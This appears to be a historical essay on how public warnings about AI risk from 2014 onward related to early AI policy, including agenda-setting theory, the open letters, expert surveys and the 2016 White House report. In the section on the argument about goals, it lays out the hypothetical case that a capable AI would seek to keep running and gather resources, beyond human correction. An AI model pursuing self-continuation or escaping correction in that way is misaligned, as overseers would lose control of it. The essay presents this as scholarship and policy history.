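# Public and political attention to AI risk and the making of early AI policy, in the United States and elsewhere

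## How issues reach government agendas, and AI before 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers techniques that let machines do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Governments have funded AI research for most of its history. Public discussion of its dangers changed from 2014 on, as well-known scientists and technology executives, and later politicians, warned that AI could do great harm. Some said it could end the human species. Within a few years, governments were holding inquiries into AI, publishing strategies for it and, in some places, passing laws. The United States led in the technology but had no coordinated federal AI policy when other countries adopted theirs, and as of December 2026 it still has no comprehensive federal AI statute.

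The warnings came before most of the policy and may have partly caused it. But governments had other reasons to act on AI, including economic growth and the fear that a rival would develop it first. Telling these motives apart requires a theory of how governments come to act on an issue, and rules about evidence.

### How a problem gets onto the agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which a government comes to treat some problems, and not others, as needing action. Officials have limited time and a nearly unlimited supply of problems. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that officials also work under ambiguity, meaning that any one problem can be interpreted in several ways. Their example is tobacco, which people have seen over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal product that adults are free to use, and as part of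 a public health epidemic. Each of these is an issue frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses one side of it. Each frame favours different remedies, such as protecting the industry as a source of revenue or controlling tobacco use to contain an epidemic. The main frames for AI have been innovation, competition between states, ethics and, later, safety.

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known account of agenda-setting in 1984, from a study of the US federal government. His multiple streams framework divides the process into three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains solutions that researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and lobbyists propose and revise, often for years, until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to elected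 politicians. The politics stream contains whatever gives people in power a motive to act, such as elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. An issue advances when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. Kingdon called the short period in which this can happen a policy window, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

The solution therefore often comes before the problem. Attention to a problem may last only weeks, and a serious proposal takes far longer to work out, so advocates keep one ready and wait for a problem that suits it. Kingdon calls such a person a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time or reputation in tying a problem to a preferred solution and getting it adopted. Signé (2026), reviewing this literature in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, notes that other scholars have since added the "problem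 broker", who works to make the public and officials see something as a problem but offers no remedy. A scientist who warns of a danger but proposes no law is a problem broker. Companies can also be policy entrepreneurs. Signé cites work on large technology firms that lobby, fund research and offer their own products as the answer to policy problems.

Attention to an issue often begins with a focusing event, a sudden, visible occurrence such as a disaster or a striking demonstration. Kingdon thought that even a major event fades unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Later research that Signé reviews found that an event's effect depends on how clear its causes and harms are and on whether organised groups are ready to take advantage of it.

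The American education law of 1958 has all of these parts. In three successive Congresses, the Senate had passed bills for federal funding of education and the House had let them all die, according to a Senate history page reproduced by STS Infrastructures, a research archive. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, suggested that an education bill might do better as a defense measure. The introduction to the Senate oral history *Stewart E. McClure* traces the law to his memo. The committee's chairman, Lister Hill, and his co-author in the House, Carl Elliott, then renamed their bill the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Mary Jolley, who was travelling with Elliott when the news of Sputnik came, told WHYY for *Why Sputnik's signal still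 reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that he said, "This is our chance to do something." President Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September 1958. School reform had been under discussion for most of the preceding decade, according to Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007).

Sputnik let people who already had the idea of federal aid to education present it in a way that could get through the House. WHYY reports that Elliott accepted the act's emphasis on science as long as students got money for their education.

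Kingdon's framework fits a system like the American one, where a president can raise a problem and still fail to get a law through Congress. It fits less obviously where one party controls both government and parliament, as in Britain, though researchers have applied it to at least 65 countries. Researchers studying countries other than the United States often find that problems and solutions come from abroad, from international organisations or from Washington. The framework can be applied so widely because it is loose, but this is also its main weakness. An analyst looking back from a new law can nearly always find something to call a policy window. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, and they take seriously the complaint that many such studies never define or measure the key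 concepts.

### Attention and adoption

People who argue about the influence of AI warnings often treat public attention, attention among politicians, and adopted policy as one thing, but each can change without the others. A million people may read an alarming article about AI without any legislator taking it up. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) complain that communication scholars studied how the press affects the public but rarely followed the effect through to policy, while policy scholars used to assume that press coverage and public concern were the same thing.

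Politicians show attention to an issue through speeches, hearings and inquiries, which are easy for them and commit them to little. Later versions of Kingdon's framework therefore split the process into two windows, one in which an issue reaches the agenda and another in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt a policy. Vetoes, the number of seats each party holds and patient coalition-building matter more in the second. Wolfe and colleagues describe one American study in which media coverage affected how fast bills moved through Congress but had no direct effect on whether they passed.

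Adopted policies also vary in how firmly they bind. A statute binds until the legislature changes it. An executive order, a US president's directive to federal agencies, lasts until a later president revokes it. Soft law (guidance, principles, voluntary commitments) sets expectations that courts will not enforce. There is a great deal of soft law on AI but little statute. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) reports that by the early 2020s dozens of countries had put forward AI strategies but few had adopted formal regulation. It also finds that US federal documents often mentioned ethics without proposing specific measures to match.

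### What counts as evidence of influence

Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that a warning influenced a policy: timing, citation in official documents, testimony from people who took part, and a match between the warning's recommendations and what the government did.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. A policy that came before a warning cannot be its result, so dates can rule out a claim of influence but do little to establish one. As Wolfe and colleagues stress, media attention sometimes precedes government attention and sometimes follows it, and the two can feed each other. In the United States in the mid-1980s, rising crime led to more coverage and then more policymaking, which led to still more coverage, and the cycle continued after crime had stopped rising. A warning and a policy may also appear together because they share a cause, such as a technical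 advance that alarms scientists and excites finance ministries in the same month. The solution may be older than the alarm, as it was in 1957. And once warnings are frequent, every policy will come soon after one, whether or not the warning influenced it.

Citation is better evidence, because it shows that officials knew of the warning and thought it worth putting on the record, but it does not show that they would have acted differently without the warning. Officials cite what will persuade their readers, and they may cite a famous scientist to support a decision that others made for other reasons. The absence of a citation is also hard to interpret, since a minister may prefer not to admit that a film or a bestseller started the discussion.

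Testimony is the closest evidence of why people acted. But people misremember, advocates overstate their influence, and officials like to take credit for others' ideas. Testimony is most credible when it goes against the speaker's interest or contradicts the official account.

A match between what campaigners requested and what a government did is stronger evidence of their influence when the request was specific and unusual. If campaigners ask for mandatory safety tests above a certain level of computing power and a government enacts that, coincidence is unlikely. An increase in research funding is very little evidence of their influence, even if they asked for it, because universities and companies were asking for the same thing.

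### Existential risk and the other worries

A match also depends on knowing which worry a policy is meant to address. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People could survive such a loss, for example if they permanently lost control of their future. With AI, the usual fear is that machines will become more capable than people and pursue aims that people can no longer correct.

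Most political discussion of AI concerned problems other than existential risk. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) gave policymakers an inventory of issues, mainly justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labour. The worry was, for example, that software used in criminal sentencing might treat some groups unfairly, or that pattern recognition might let companies and states infer what people had not told them. Job losses and autonomous weapons were older concerns. All of these problems can be grave, and people were already documenting some of them, but a society can in principle recover from them through courts, compensation or new law. Concern about existential risk rested on arguments about future systems, and an existential catastrophe is by definition one from which recovery is impossible.

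Calo put existential risk in a separate section, called the fear of it "oddly tenacious", and conceded that if the fear were justified, the risk would seem to dwarf the other issues. Many people in the field shared his irritation, and others thought he had the priorities backwards. Separating existential risk from other AI issues helps in tracing influence, because a government that responds to a warning about extinction with a retraining scheme has paid attention to AI without acting on the warning.

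### A field to fund and a race to win

Before 2014, governments mostly considered whether AI deserved public money and whether another country was ahead. Worries about its effects on society rarely led to government action. Calo mentions calls in 1960 for John F. Kennedy to hold a conference on robots and labour, which Kennedy declined to do.

Disputes over funding could end badly for AI researchers, whose critics complained that the field did too little. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill concluded, in a report for the government's Science Research Council, that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its promoters had promised. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) cites archival work suggesting that the council had steered him towards that verdict. Researchers call the lean years that followed an "AI winter", and date another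 to the early 1990s.

International competition revived funding for AI in the 1980s. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort under the Ministry of International Trade and Industry to build computers that could reason, and work began the following year. Other governments took notice because Japanese firms had already taken much of the market for memory chips. Britain sent a mission to Tokyo in October 1981 to explore collaboration, then started the Alvey programme, and the European Community launched ESPRIT. *Project START*, an article from the computing press, lists both programmes as responses to "Japan's challenge", along with MCC, a research consortium of American microelectronics firms.

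The largest American government response was the Strategic Computing Initiative. Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research in the hope of achieving machine intelligence. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) reconstructed the initiative's origins from documents and interviews. Their history is a good test of the four kinds of evidence, because here the four kinds support different conclusions.

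DARPA's leaders used competition with Japan to argue for the programme's funding, although they did not believe Japan was ahead. The timing is consistent with a reaction to Japan, as DARPA had a written proposal by September 1982 and President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, justified a budget of roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years by pointing to Japanese plans to outspend the United States on AI. But he and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had visited Japan and come home convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, and he said he had used the argument "unabashedly" on members of Congress. The programme's contents support his account, because the plan met some of Kahn's wish to rebuild research that he thought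 the cuts of the 1970s had left short of money, and some of Cooper's wish for military applications.

Concern about Japan persuaded Congress to support Strategic Computing, although DARPA had not got the idea from Japan. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, co-author of a 1983 book on the Japanese threat, told a House committee that the age of reasoning machines was inevitable. Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. Some critics saw a programme for "killer robots", and two eminent computer scientists on an advisory panel doubted that AI was ready for what DARPA had promised. Neither objection delayed the funding. The doubts about readiness proved sound, as Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence DARPA had promised and Japan's Fifth Generation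 project failed commercially.

None of these programmes was a national AI strategy, meaning a coordinated set of government policies on AI with stated aims. Strategic Computing belonged to one agency of one department, and nobody involved was responsible for deciding what the United States as a whole should seek from AI or try to prevent.

Interest in AI revived because of a technical advance. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple connected units, in ImageNet, an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. The right label was missing from their program's five best guesses about 15 percent of the time, against about 26 percent for the runner-up. The underlying method, deep learning, was decades old, but Calo explains that much faster computers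 and much more data had made it work. Companies responded before Congress did. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013, and technology firms went on to hire leading scientists away from universities. Calo found no hearing on AI in either chamber of Congress before 2016, though this leaves out Feigenbaum's appearance in the 1980s, when he spoke about Japan.

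## Public warnings about AI, 2014–2015

The best-known warnings of 2014 and 2015 came from physicists, a philosopher, the car and rocket maker Elon Musk and, before long, AI researchers. They spoke mainly to newspaper readers, conference audiences and each other, and most of them wanted more research. Only Musk and the signatories of a letter on autonomous weapons asked governments for rules, and Musk did not say what the rules should be.

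### Warnings in the press, 2014

The Independent published the earliest of these warnings, *Stephen Hawking*, on 1 May 2014. Hawking, a cosmologist, wrote it with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, they argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. They pointed to recent progress, such as self-driving cars and the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and to the money companies were putting into the field. They added that no physical law prevents matter from being organised to compute better than a human brain, and recalled Irving Good's 1965 point that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design.

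The four scientists listed the dangers in the order they might arrive, starting with weapons that choose their own targets, followed by economic upheaval and later the possibility that nobody could control the machines at all. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Moss (2014), writing for the Cambridge philosophy faculty, described the article as a call for more research. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell had a stake in this because, as Moss noted, they all advised one of these institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

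Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, warned about the risks of advanced AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) described the book's subject as the future of AI and the risks it may pose to human civilisation. Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

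He went further on 24 October, at an event for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Answering a question from the audience, he guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat", Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. He also said he was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", a request he repeated to US state governors in 2017. Journalists preferred another of his lines, which Kedmey (2014) used in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Musk had also invested in AI, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the field. He, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had together put $40 million into Vicarious, which hoped to build a machine that could think like a person.

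Hawking's starkest statement also came in answer to a question, this time about the new system Intel had built to help him speak. It used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, he said that primitive AI had proved very useful but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Like Good, he argued that a machine that matched people could redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. For an opposing view, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot. He expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" but conceded that nobody could know what would happen after that.

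### The argument about goals

Neither Musk's demon nor Hawking's race with evolution explains why a machine would harm anyone. The argument that does came from Bostrom, Russell and a few others. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, put it in ordinary language in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. It has four steps:

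1. Engineers will at some point build machines that make and carry out their own plans in pursuit of a goal, and that do so better than people can.
2. Human values are very hard to pin down, so the goal that engineers give a machine may differ from what people want.
3. A machine is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running and has more computing power and materials. A sufficiently capable machine will therefore try to secure these things, whatever its goal is.
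4. People need many of the same resources, so the machine may destroy them as a side effect of doing its task well.

A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible could be dangerous to people without hating them. As Muehlhauser's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

The argument does not depend on such machines being conscious, malicious or close to arriving. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start early because they thought making such machines safe would take decades of research and coordination. He also admitted that the steps of the argument do not prove the threat is serious, since the technical problem might be easier than it looked, or governments might cooperate as they had over ozone-damaging chemicals.

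People who accepted these warnings in 2014 had a reason to fund research but much less to propose to legislators. Nobody knew how to build a machine with the right goals, so there was no way to write a rule requiring companies to do it.

### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. An open letter followed. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre, dates the letter to 11 January and counts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. Within a week, over 4,000 people had signed.

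The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild and never mentions extinction. The signatories praised the potential benefits of AI, including an end to disease and poverty, and recommended more research because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". According to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), an accompanying 12-page document divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control, and summed up control as "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The document also raised legal questions, such as who is liable for an autonomous vehicle and what "meaningful human control" of a weapon would be.

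The letter was so mild that people who disagreed about the dangers of AI could all sign it, so a signature is weak evidence that the signatory feared a catastrophe. The signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind and two leading deep learning researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, although both publicly criticised the alarm about superintelligence.

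The letter did bring in money. On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million to distribute as research grants. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of Muehlhauser's institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the gift equalled about five years of their combined budgets.

The second letter made a different request and warned of a different danger, that people would use machines to kill other people. Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, presented it on 28 July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign that already wanted autonomous weapons banned, published the full text. The signatories defined these weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This definition includes an armed quadcopter that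 hunts for people of a certain description, but excludes a drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision.

The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years. They warned that if any major military power went ahead, others would follow, and that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov rifle. Terrorists and dictators would then get them. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as precedents. They also worried that a public backlash against such weapons would hurt the rest of AI, their own field.

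*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) announced a letter that more than 1,700 researchers and 11,000 other people had already signed. The count later reached 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others.

This letter is the easiest of the 2014–2015 warnings to test for influence, because its signatories wanted something specific from an identifiable body. Robohub's press release, *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), said the letter was meant to urge the United Nations to support a ban, and noted that states had discussed the subject in April under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. The letter therefore cannot have started the diplomatic talks. It has not brought about a treaty either. The Future of Life Institute reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating one.

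### What changed in public attention

The best direct study of the warnings' effect on the public is Neri and Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020). They collected Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and how people came to associate AI with risk. They interpreted the data using the social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. According to this framework, most people learn of a hazard from others, such as scientists, journalists and acquaintances, who can each make the danger seem larger or smaller as they pass it on. The public's perception then has effects of its own, such as demands for regulation or a loss of trust in institutions, which can extend far beyond the direct harm.

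Neri and Cozman found that Twitter users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk spoke at MIT and Hawking gave his interview to the BBC. They attribute the change to experts who took public positions and stress that no actual disaster caused it. The framework they use is usually applied to hazards like the Zika epidemic, where people are already falling ill. With AI, statements by famous people took the place of a focusing event. Neri and Cozman count the founding of new companies and institutes among the secondary effects, and cite a White House initiative as an example of an institutional response.

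The finding is plausible, but much of it rests on timing. Neri and Cozman did not trace how the idea spread from one account to another, which they say would require a separate network analysis. Twitter users are also an unusual sample of the public, and it is generous to call Musk and Hawking experts, since neither had done substantial work on AI. Russell had, and his article with Hawking in May explained the reasoning more fully than Musk or Hawking did that autumn. Yet the association became popular only after the shorter, more frightening autumn remarks. The study measures what people thought about AI, but not whether governments responded. Galanos examined that question by looking for traces of the warnings in official documents.

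The *New York Times* had been writing more about AI for about five years before the public warnings of 2014. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million of the newspaper's articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark which hopes and fears from a list it mentioned. The share of articles that discussed AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009.

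Coverage was also more optimistic than the warnings might suggest. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, even as the total grew. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI rose to more than three times its level in the 1980s, and worries about ethics and jobs also grew.

These figures are rough. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present even if only one of the three workers saw it, and when they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one paragraph in five was a false alarm. They found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, so a few articles could move the figure for any one year. To check whether the trend held beyond one newspaper, they trained a program to recognise the same fear in posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015, and it found a similar rise. Horvitz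 was not neutral. He directed research at Microsoft, had co-chaired a professional panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09 and signed the January 2015 letter.

A third measure gives a later date. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched English-language news for articles that used the phrase "existential risk" together with AI. She found over 2,000 since 2005, with a marked increase only from about 2017. She attributed the increase to technical advances and growing ethical concern about algorithms. Together, the three studies suggest that the warnings changed what people associated with AI more than how much they heard about it. Journalists were already covering AI because it had started to work. The warnings led some readers to think that AI might kill them, and the specialists' vocabulary entered news coverage a few years later.

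Critics have often complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, participants who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems such as discrimination and job losses. The experiments date from the 2020s, so they can only suggest how readers reacted in 2014.

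### The objections of AI researchers

Many people who built AI systems thought the fear was misplaced. Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu, became the most quoted of them after an interview in early 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that the problem might become real in hundreds or thousands of years, but that nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

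Ng's reasons were technical. He saw no path from the software of the day to a machine that could turn against people, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His example was translation programs, which had processed far more English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. In his own written answer in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than earlier waves of automation had.

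*Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) reported that Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Yann LeCun said that such scenarios were so far off that people could write science fiction about them. He also worried about hype, which he believed had already "killed" AI four times in five decades. Researchers who remembered the AI winters knew that disappointment could lead to funding cuts.

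These objections weaken the argument about goals less than they seem to. Littman was rejecting the idea of a machine that wakes up, which the argument does not require. Ng's point about distance is stronger, but it is an objection to the timetable. If safety research takes decades and nobody can say when human-level AI will arrive, waiting is risky. Ng responded to this concern at a December 2015 conference, described in Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). He said that even the best forecasters cannot see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, answered that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years cannot rule out human-level AI in twenty.

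Press reports tended to set worried celebrities against calm engineers. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed this account in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, which listed prominent researchers who had said in public that advanced AI might be very dangerous or deserved serious study. Besides Russell, they included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, who expected that superhuman machines "will not be under our control". Alexander, like the journalists, chose his names to make a point, so the list shows that some people within the field shared the fear but not how common it was.

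Alexander also thought the two camps were closer than their rhetoric suggested. LeCun, asked to clarify, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, people should still think about it, design precautions and set up ethics panels, as biologists had done before genetic engineering was widespread. Horvitz, whom reporters often cited as a sceptic, said the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Neither side wanted to ban AI research, and both were content for a few capable people to start work on the problem. According to Krakovna, Ng himself endorsed long-term safety research at the December conference, as long as someone else did it. Alexander thought the real disagreement was about how fast things might go wrong. Those who expected a gradual approach to human-level AI thought they could deal with problems as they appeared, while those who thought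 a machine might improve itself very quickly believed the solution had to exist beforehand.

### What the surveys found

Surveys did not settle how many researchers were worried, and each side found results to quote. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed groups of AI researchers, including the hundred most cited. According to Slate Star Codex, respondents on average gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Muehlhauser reported that the most-cited group assigned an average probability of 40 percent to an outcome that was "on balance good" and 8 percent to an existential catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that more than half of the respondents in that group saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

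Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell were replying to Etzioni, who had run a survey of his own in 2016. He asked when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent of respondents chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni treated this as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had never asked about a threat. Russell, one of the best-known people to warn of the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years". They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, governments should also ignore climate change. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher's insult to Bostrom but maintained that claims about the risk needed data.

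Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey could show. The survey they preferred also has limits, since researchers who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to answer, and being good at building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting. A larger survey in 2017 had similar results. According to Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), machine-learning researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent, but disagreed about whether this made the problem important to work on. A minister who asked for the scientific consensus in those years would have heard that catastrophe was unlikely but possible, and that scientists disagreed about whether to do anything about it.

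### How the positions have moved

Some of the people who had warned about AI responded by building it themselves. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others backed OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. According to Krakovna, they thought breakthroughs would be safer in an organisation free of financial interests than in a few profit-seeking corporations. OpenAI was the first large organisation to grow out of the fear of AI. Seven years later its chatbot, ChatGPT, set off a much larger round of public alarm.

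Several researchers have become more worried. Hinton, who had signed the mild letter of January 2015, left Google in 2023 and warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, in the same spring that two new open letters appeared. LeCun has moved the other way, at least in tone. In 2015 he thought an AI uprising was unlikely but accepted that it deserved some precautions. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he also called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". Eleven days later, in Seoul, he rejected calls from Amodei, Altman and others to slow development. Park (2026), in the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, wrote that he expected AI to advance gradually in many fields and thought that, with proper safety standards, building it would be safer than building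 a jet aircraft. He also said that current systems only reproduce what people already know, except in mathematics and software, an exception that no sceptic had needed to make in 2015.

By late 2026 the press could present a sceptic as going against prevailing opinion. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that such talk did great harm once it became "the dominant discourse". Cerf, who interviewed him, wrote that alarm had come to dominate in just a few weeks, and attributed the outcry to a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026.

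The demands of people worried about AI have also changed. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up had become one of the main disputes about the technology. In 2015 Alexander wrote that the movement's leaders agreed with the sceptics that demanding bans on AI research was foolish. Ten years later the Future of Life Institute, whose first letter had requested only research, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

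## First government inquiries, 2016

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI. The European Parliament was already drafting a resolution on robots, which it adopted in February 2017. In all three inquiries, someone raised the possibility of machines one day escaping human control. The inquiries recommended research, standing bodies, codes of conduct and liability rules, none of which would have stopped anyone from building such a machine.

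### The White House inquiry

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, led the American inquiry. In May 2016 the administration set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA and the Social Security Administration. Between 24 May and 7 July the office co-hosted five public workshops, on law and governance, AI for social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and social and economic effects. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The office also asked the public for written comments and received 161.

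The main result was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, attributed the inquiry to technical progress. On the ImageNet contest, the best program's error rate had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. The council also said it was building on three earlier White House reports on big data, which had examined privacy and discrimination. The first came out on 1 May 2014, the day the Independent published Hawking's article, so the public warnings cannot have started this line of work, though they may have widened it.

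Most commenters thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise for the time being. They wanted agencies to adapt their existing rules instead, for instance by revising car safety standards to cover self-driving vehicles. The council agreed, and wanted officials to start by asking whether the existing rules that covered a risk were adequate, and to limit how much any new rules would hinder innovation.

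### The case for setting superintelligence aside

The council described an "intelligence explosion" of the kind Good had foreseen, and a "dystopian vision" that leaves people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It added that science fiction writers had long told this story and that "some influential industry leaders", whom it did not name, had recently drawn attention to it. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

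Part of the council's reasoning was that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, seemed a long way from the specialised programs of the day. The council agreed with experts in private companies that it was at least decades off. In a covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council noted that AI researchers had often been too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. The council also doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, since machines might keep improving gradually even after they had overtaken people.

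The council's own evidence did not justify the phrase "very unlikely." The council cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, and respondents who gave human-level AI even odds by 2040 can hardly have thought it very unlikely by 2036. The council replied that such predictions were highly uncertain and noted a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. But that is equally a reason to distrust a confident forecast that something will not happen for 20 years.

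The council also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the government could best prepare for speculative risks by addressing existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Someone who took superintelligence very seriously could accept this, since the signatories of the January 2015 open letter had requested only research.

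The argument fails if some measure is worth taking early only because the fears might be right, and the council came close to identifying such a measure. It observed that commercial laboratories still published most of their findings, but that competition might make them more secretive and their progress harder to monitor. A government worried about superintelligence would have had much more reason than an unworried one to secure a legal right to information while the laboratories were still open. The council recommended that companies voluntarily keep the government informed.

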